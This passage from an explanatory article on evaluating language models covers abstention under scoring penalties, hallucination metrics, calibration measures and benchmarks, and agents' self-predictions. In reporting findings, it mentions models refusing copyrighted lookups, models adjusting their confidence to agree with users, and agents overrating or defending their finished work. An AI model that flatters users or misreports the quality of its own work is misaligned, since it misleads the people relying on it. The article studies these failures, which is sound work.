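|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first two columns show the conflict between accuracy and reliability. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

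When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score. At L = 0, though, the improvement came partly from a change in procedure. The question told the models never to abstain, so they chose the better of their two answers instead. The improvement at L = 1 is better evidence for the proposal, because there the models used the same check as before.

The table also shows how much accuracy depends on how readily a model guesses. Without a stated rule, GPT-5 was 12 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5. When both were told to guess, the gap fell to 4 points. Most of the original difference came from questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had declined to answer, some of which it could answer correctly.

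Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A positive score requires more than three right answers for every wrong one at L = 3, and more than nine at L = 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The check raised their scores at these penalties too.

### Following the rule or just abstaining more

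A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting to the mention of abstention without understanding the rule. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The questions were short and factual, and the prompts stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording.

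Moon added one line to some prompts, telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to increase. But four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also moved by at most 3.4 points. Individual answers are more informative. If a model's chance of being right stays the same, it has no good reason to decline a question at a threshold of 50% and then answer it at 75%. One model made inconsistent choices of this kind on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%.

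To rule out the possibility that the models couldn't judge their own chances of being right, Moon told them the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a more lenient 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but when Moon also asked it to keep replies to a few words, it answered more than 93%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it also lost this caution when asked for short replies.

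These models are small, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. The method is still useful for larger models. An evaluator who uses open rubrics should vary the threshold and compare answers to the same questions at each one, because the wording alone can cause a high abstention rate at a single threshold.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions from professional fields, with a fixed penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the first version at the testing company Artificial Analysis and describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. That version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

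GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out or reworded ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law to one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The error rates therefore apply to difficult questions and are likely to be much higher than in everyday use.

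The models had no search or other tools. They were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty for a wrong answer was. A grading model sorted the replies into four groups. For one question about the heat content of coal coke, the correct answer was 24.8 million Btu per ton. A reply of 25 was partially correct because it wasn't precise enough, a reply of 28 was incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counted as not attempted.

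With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a unattempted answers, the three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The company originally called the net score the Omniscience Index. Partial answers neither gain nor lose points. A hedged guess can also count as an abstention. In one of the grader's examples, a reply says it doesn't know who proposed a philosophical thought experiment but names two candidates, one of them correct. The grader must mark this reply as not attempted.

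At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
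| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but had a lower net score than Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also found that the top model varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus was first in law and Grok 4 was first in health.

The company published 600 of the original questions and kept the other 5,400 private so developers couldn't train on them. It chose the public sample to give about the same overall scores as the full set, and warned that the sample was too small to compare models within a field.

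The test changed so much in version 1.1, from October 2026, that scores from the two versions are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing all 600 published ones and those that had become too easy. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

The new version has its own public sample. Across 86 models at launch, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. An outsider can therefore estimate a model's overall score well from the public questions. The close match at launch is weak evidence about leaks, because developers had had little time to train on the new sample. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leaked answers will be an obvious possible cause.

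### Why a higher hallucination rate can mean fewer errors

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, and it is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Take two imaginary models and 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of questions attempted | Net score |
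|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70 | 21 | 9 | 70% | 23% | 49 |
| Model D | 20 | 32 | 48 | 40% | 62% | −12 |

Model C has the higher hallucination rate because it gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know" on 21 of the 30 questions it doesn't get right, while D does so on 32 of 80. But D gives more wrong answers in total, and when it does answer, it is far more likely to be wrong.

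Learning a new fact can make a model's hallucination rate worse. If C correctly answers a question it had left unanswered, its wrong answers stay at 21, but the questions it doesn't answer correctly fall from 30 to 29, so its rate rises from 70% to 72%.

Something similar happened with two Claude models on the original version of the test. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same net score as its predecessor, Fable 5, even though its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while wrong answers rose from about 22.0% of all questions to about 23.8%. Both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change.

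News reports often give the rate without the other figures needed to interpret it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5 had risen 14 points to 50%. This means that when Opus 5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

### The most accurate model and the most cautious ones

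On version 1.1, the leaders differ from one measure to the next. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these top three:

| Rank | Accuracy | Net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 | Command A+, 14% |

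The labels "max" and "xhigh" refer to how much the model reasons before answering. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious. Its accuracy must be below about 49%, because it is not among the top three for net score.

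Some of the answers credited to the newer Claude models may have come from an older one. Artificial Analysis labels the Claude results "default fallback", which means that a question flagged for safety can be passed to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened on about 8% of tasks across its whole set of benchmarks, mostly scientific questions.

The choice between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on how much a wrong answer costs:

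| Penalty L | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | about 59 |
| 0.5 | about 57 | about 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon score roughly the same when each wrong answer loses half a point. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1 because it gets more questions right. Someone who can't check would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

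### Silent models and arbitrary penalties

A model that refuses every question has a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at the 2025 launch, ahead of GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no real model came close to refusing everything. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Leading models now score around 50, so a model that refused every question could no longer compete with them, although it would still beat any model that is wrong more often than right.

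This may be less of a flaw than it seems. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, users are better off without a model that is usually wrong. A ranking by net score misleads only readers who take it as a ranking of knowledge. The hallucination rate has a worse version of the problem, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model that never answers would earn 5 of these 15 points, slightly more than the 4.9 or so that GPT-5's launch results would have earned. The formula can also penalise a correct answer. When model C answers one more question correctly, it gains 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.12 because its hallucination rate rises. By contrast, a correct answer always raises the net score.

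The other objection is that a penalty of 1 is arbitrary. As Kalai and colleagues note, a made-up expansion of an acronym does much less harm than a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a penalty of half a point. This would be just as arbitrary but more lenient, giving a model that answers everything and is right half the time a score of 25 instead of 0.

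It is better to publish the percentages of right, wrong and unanswered questions, so that readers can apply whatever penalty suits their purpose. But those percentages describe a model's behaviour under only one set of instructions. Judging by its first run on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini should score 16% when wrong answers carry no penalty. It scored 21.8% when Kalai and colleagues told it that there was no penalty. To find out whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes, an evaluator has to state several penalties and run the test with each one.

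## Whether a model's confidence matches its results

A rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right" helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that estimates this well is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Evaluators test calibration in much the same way as accuracy, but they also collect a confidence figure with each answer.

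### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.87 here.

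*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of a model's confidence: its token probabilities, the confidence it states (such as "I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

One reason is that token probabilities measure how likely the wording is. Suppose a model always gives 1999 as the year Kiribati joined the United Nations, but is equally likely to write "1999", "In 1999" or "It joined in 1999". Each version gets a probability of about a third, which understates the model's confidence in the year. Conversely, a wrong result may get a probability close to 100% if the model has just written out a faulty calculation that leads to it.

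A model's stated confidence is text the model generates, and it depends on how the evaluator asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities, at least for models trained to follow instructions. Evaluators often have to rely on it because many companies don't give outsiders access to token probabilities.

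Hedging is the hardest signal to score, since "probably" has no agreed value, but readers respond to it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that Steyvers and co-authors found in 2025 that people adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. People tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds sure and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. Tone can mislead them, because leading models tested on legal questions presented invented court decisions with complete confidence. Hedging on every answer wouldn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones either.

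### Measuring calibration

Let sᵢ be the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (number of answers in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

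The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC is the AUC from the section on skill profiles, applied to a model's own confidence:

AUROC = P(a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) + ½ × P(they have equal confidence)

On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Three imaginary models each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model E's stated confidence is 70% on every question. Model F's is 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Model G gives the same answers as F, but its stated confidence is 99% where F's is 90%, and 90% where F's is 40%.

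| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| F | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| G | 70% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Model E's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Model G's confidence figures are far too high, but they separate its better answers from its worse ones exactly as well as F's do. Someone who knew how G's confidence relates to its accuracy could read 99% as 90% and 90% as 40%, which would give the same figures as model F.

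### Bins and honest reporting

The choice of bins can hide errors or create them. Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and gets 40 right, then assigns 80% on another 50 and gets 30 right. It is less accurate when it is more confident. The ECE is 0.2 if the two groups fall into separate bins, but 0 if they fall into one wide bin, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 70%.

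Very narrow bins make the ECE too high. A bin that holds a single answer has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, so if each answer had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of about 70% on every answer would have an ECE of around 0.42.

The Brier score avoids bins and is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. If the chance of being right is p and the model says s, the expected score is

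p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when s equals p. Without the squares, a model could score better by exaggerating its confidence. If it had a 70% chance of being right, its expected absolute error would be 0.42 with a stated confidence of 70% but only 0.30 with a stated confidence of 100%.

The second term, p(1 − p), complicates comparisons between models. It is largest when the chance of being right is 50% and zero when success or failure is certain. A model whose confidence matches its chance of being right therefore gets a worse Brier score on questions it has an even chance of solving than on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

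### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The benchmark, released in July 2026, has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning. One question puts a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, turns the mug upside down on a table and asks where the marble is.
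- Mathematics in which a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. In the prompt, 25 meant a random guess among four options. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

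The researchers compare the results with a Brier score of 0.1875, which a random guesser would get by always giving 25% confidence. Five models scored worse. This is a strange baseline for models that get most questions right, because a model with 50% accuracy that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25 and appear worse than the guesser. It is fairer to compare each model's score with the one it would have got by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, as model E does. The last column shows that score, calculated from the published accuracies.

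| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

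Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, where lower is better, but accuracy accounts for more of Gemini's result. Compared with the constant answer, Gemini's confidence figures lowered its score by 28%, Claude's by 44%, and the volunteer's by half. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that two models beat the human score, but the margin is 0.002, the models' own scores varied by more than that between runs, and the comparison involves one person.

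Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence was either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it had little relation to whether the answer was right. The model was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. Models from OpenAI and from Google's 2.5 generation refused some of the word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of all questions. The benchmark counts these cases as random guesses with 25% confidence, so a model is penalized less for refusing than for being confidently wrong.

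On the unknowable questions, the better models said 25% but were right well over a quarter of the time. The researchers call this underconfidence. It may also mean that the questions were easier to guess than intended, since some colours are more likely for a kiosk than others. (The volunteer got 28% of them right.)

Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning also seemed to help GPT-5, whose Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The last two scores are too close to rank.

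### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

An overconfident answer does harm when someone acts on it. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, base a score on this harm, using the same penalties as the open rubrics described earlier. A user with threshold t accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence is at least t. The user then gains 1 point if the answer is right or loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong.

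The Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, averages the outcome over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence s gets past every threshold up to s, so a right answer earns s. For a wrong answer, adding up the penalties over the same range gives

s + ln(1 − s)

which is always negative for confidence above zero.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
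| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | −8.21 |

BAS is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Models E, F and G score 0.34, 0.44 and 0.13. A model that always reports zero confidence scores 0, since nearly every user would reject its answers.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on SimpleQA, medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy (19% and 20%) and ECE (68% and 69%), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence, which barely affects ECE.

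This sensitivity is also a weakness. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so evaluators have to cap confidence below that. Raising the cap from 99% to 99.99% more than doubles the penalty for a model's most confident mistakes, as the table shows. The score also gives every threshold equal weight, although few people would accept an answer with a 5% chance of being right. Wu and colleagues offer a version with adjustable weights.

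The researchers also tried to improve the confidence figures. Asking for three candidate answers with probabilities, and using the most likely one, raised Llama's BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. This method gave the best result for all five models in that comparison, perhaps because listing alternatives makes a model less likely to put 99% on one of them.

The other method is recalibration, which uses a set of marked answers to learn how often answers at each confidence level are right. It cut Llama's ECE from 68% to 1.5% and raised its BAS to 0.02. However, a model with Llama's 19.4% accuracy would also get 0.02 by reporting 19.4% confidence in every answer. Recalibration stopped the overconfidence without giving users much help in picking out the right answers.

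Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for models in use, because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. They are right about a user who sees a single answer labelled "95% sure". For a developer, though, a low AUROC seems a worse problem than poor calibration. A developer can correct inflated confidence with a few hundred graded answers, provided the questions resemble those users will ask, but this correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence.

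### Calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*

*Humanity's Last Exam* asks models to state their confidence from 0% to 100% and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This error is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so large gaps count for more and the result is never lower than the ECE for the same bins. At launch in early 2025, the errors ranged from 73% to 89%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors.

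In late November 2026, the leading system on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second- and third-place systems had almost the same accuracy but calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

A model's average confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its calibration error.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence at most |
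|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at launch | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| o1, at launch | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Third place, November 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |

If a model reported 94% confidence in every answer, raising its accuracy from 3% to 55% would cut its calibration error from 91% to 39%, even if it became no better at identifying its mistakes. The leading system's figures are consistent with this. The second-placed system must have reported much lower confidence. GPT-5 must also have reported lower confidence than GPT-4o, so higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement in calibration since launch.

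GPT-4o's results show how misleading a good calibration figure can be. Wu and colleagues found that its ECE was 3.5% on the medical questions, where it answered 91% correctly, and 70.5% on SimpleQA, where it answered 21% correctly. These figures put its average confidence between 88% and 95% on the first test and at no more than 92% on the second. It seems to have reported roughly 90% confidence on both tests and on *Humanity's Last Exam*, and this happened to match its accuracy on the medical questions.

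The exam's design also makes models look more overconfident than they are in general. Its creators kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% confident in its answers to a thousand questions and gets a hundred wrong. On a test made from those hundred, it would show 90% confidence with no right answers. This affects the launch results most, because later models weren't used to select the questions.

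Easy questions can show whether a model is underconfident. In April 2025, Scale AI tested several OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reasoning model o3 got 96.7% right, but its average confidence was only 84%. Its calibration error was 24%, nearly twice the average gap of 13 points, so its confidence must have been much too low on some answers. o4-mini had about the same accuracy, with an average confidence of 99% and a calibration error of 3%.

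Overconfidence on the exam is now also used in safety rankings. It is one of six tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, according to the organisation's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The others include tests of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer dangerous biology questions.

### Predicting success before trying

When a model states its confidence along with its answer, it has already done the work. For an agent that might spend hours on a task or damage something along the way, an estimate of its chance of success is more useful before it starts.

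Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at such predictions, except in the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Models trained to reason did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

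The researchers also let models experience failures before deciding whether to take on further tasks where failure carried a large penalty. Some became less overconfident and made much better decisions, while others carried on as before. It would be worth testing any agent for this, since one that learns from a few failures needs less supervision than one that doesn't, even if both start out equally overconfident.

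Sometimes an agent can't complete a task because it lacks a required tool. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often kept going anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most tasks when no tools were missing, but GPT-5.5 was better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Depending on the model, runs that ended in failure used 2.3 to 5 times as many resources as runs in which the agent stopped early.

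An agent doesn't necessarily judge its success more accurately after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), the widest gap between predicted and actual success was for a Gemini model that had finished its tasks. It predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Agents tended to be best calibrated when told to look for bugs in the work instead of being asked whether it was correct. A plain request for a review may lead an agent to defend what it has just done.

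AUROC also needs careful interpretation when it is used to assess agents' predictions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested agents based on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The agents carried out household tasks in a text simulation and gave a confidence figure at each step. In two sets of results, the AUROC was 0.88 and 0.74 for comparisons between different tasks, but 0.65 in both sets for comparisons between attempts at the same task.

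The higher figures show that the agents had some idea of which tasks were hard. The lower ones concern whether an agent could tell that a particular attempt was going wrong, which is what someone watching it would want to know. Simply counting the steps taken so far did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 and 0.68, presumably because attempts that drag on tend to fail. (At the very first step, the agents were no better than chance at telling attempts at the same task apart. This is no surprise, since the attempts had not yet diverged.)

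### How later training can damage calibration

Pretraining rewards accurate token probabilities. It scores the model by the logarithm of the probability assigned to each actual next token, which is a proper scoring rule. If "52" follows a certain passage 60% of the time and "50" follows it 40% of the time, the model scores best on average by assigning them probabilities of 60% and 40%.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward, changes the incentive. Suppose 52 has a 60% chance of being right and 50 has a 40% chance, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model answers 52 with probability q, its expected reward is

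0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards answering 52 every time. The token's probability rises towards 100%, while the chance of being right stays at 60%. Developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the classic evidence on this question, documents how calibration changed after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it to support their claim that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks after pretraining but become less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves.

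They add two further causes. Training on human preferences can make a model adjust its confidence to agree with the user. In a 2026 study that Sanz-Guerrero co-wrote, models trained to follow instructions were also significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. That difference would help explain why agents rate their finished work so highly.

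Still, poor stated confidence is not inevitable. The argument about rewards concerns token probabilities, and a reward for the final answer alone neither encourages nor discourages accurate stated confidence. A developer could encourage it by subtracting the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on ConfidenceBench even after a lot of training beyond pretraining.

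The evidence on training models to reason is also mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which such training could make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. Their own result for GPT-5 suggests the opposite, but it compares different amounts of reasoning by a single trained model, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training.

### What developers report

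Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration figures in the public reports on nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The reports covered dozens of benchmarks but gave no calibration figures. The researchers describe their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The review also doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

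Outside evaluators provide some of the missing calibration figures. Of the 55 entries on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late November, 53 were listed with a calibration error. Sonnet 5.5, marked as new, was one of the two listed without one.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. This would take little extra work for tests with clear right answers, because the answers are already graded and asking the model for a probability adds one line to the prompt. Calibration is harder to measure for long free-form answers, because an answer can be partly right and it is unclear which of its claims a single confidence figure refers to.

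If the new column held only the ECE, a developer could bring it close to zero by training a model to state its average accuracy on every question, as model E does. The Brier score would be harder to game, but it also rewards accuracy. Publishing the stated confidence next to each mark in the response matrix would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

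## Telling missing knowledge from chance

A well-calibrated model can have 50% confidence in an answer for two reasons. It may lack a fact that would settle the matter, or there may be no such fact to learn. The first kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, and more information would remove it. For example, a model that is unsure when Kiribati joined the United Nations could find out with a web search. The second kind is called aleatoric. It comes from chance, as with the next number on a roulette wheel, or from an ambiguous question, and further study would not reduce it.

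A single probability can't separate missing knowledge from chance. Suppose someone has a trick coin and a coin they know is fair. They know the trick coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal chance, but not which.

| Prediction | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 50% | 100% |
| Ten heads in a row | about 0.1% | 50% |

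Suppose this person wins a pound for every head in 100 tosses and can choose the coin each time. With the fair coin alone, they would win £50 on average. They would do better to toss the trick coin once, keep using it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair coin. This strategy wins £100 half the time and £49.50 on average the other half, or about £75 overall. Nobody could find it from predictions for the next toss, because those are the same for both coins.

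### Scoring several outcomes at once

To see the difference, an evaluator has to test predictions about several outcomes jointly. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, do this by extending log-loss, the usual training objective for language models, to a sequence of τ outcomes:

joint log-loss = −average of ln P(Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_τ)

Here P is the probability the predictor gave in advance to the whole sequence that occurred. Lower values of the measure are better, and with τ = 1 it is ordinary log-loss.

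Suppose the trick coin lands heads ten times. Someone who mistook it for a fair coin would have a joint log-loss of −ln(1/1024) = 6.93, while someone who described it correctly would have a loss of −ln(1/2) = 0.69. On the first toss alone, both would have a loss of 0.69.

Joint predictions matter even when nobody can learn from one outcome before the next. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer of unknown taste. Film 1 is almost certain to please one type of viewer and almost certain to displease the other, and film 2 does the reverse. Films 3 and 4 each have a 73% chance of pleasing one type and a 50% chance of pleasing the other. If the two types are equally common, films 3 and 4 are individually more likely to please, at 62% against 50%. But there is a 13% chance that the viewer likes neither, while the viewer is almost certain to like film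 1 or film 2.

Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for repeated choices among K options with unknown chances of success. Regret is the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Over T choices, a suitable algorithm has a regret of at most

√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T

where ε is a limit on the error of the joint predictions over τ outcomes. The first term grows more slowly than T, so its cost per choice fades away. The bracket is a cost that could remain on every choice, and it shrinks as the predictions become more accurate and cover more outcomes.

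This guarantee is loose. With ten options, getting K/√(2τ) down to 0.1 requires predictions that cover 5,000 outcomes. Wen and colleagues also cite Wang and co-authors (2021), who held the competing view that joint scores add little in practice to scores on single predictions. The proof can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't show how much real predictors differ.

### The Neural Testbed

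Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, tested the idea on artificial problems whose true probabilities they knew. The procedure was as follows:

1. Generate a random neural network. For any point on a plane, it gives the probability that the point belongs to one of two classes.
2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 labelled points from it and train a learning method on them.
3. Ask the method to predict the labels of new points, first one at a time and then ten together.
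4. Compare its loss with that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

The comparison covered seven tuned methods, four of which are in the table. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions the tester averages. Prior functions are fixed random functions added to each network in an ensemble so that the networks' predictions still differ where training data are scarce. Langevin sampling is a much slower method that would reach the ideal answer with unlimited computing.

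| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Excess loss, one label | Excess loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

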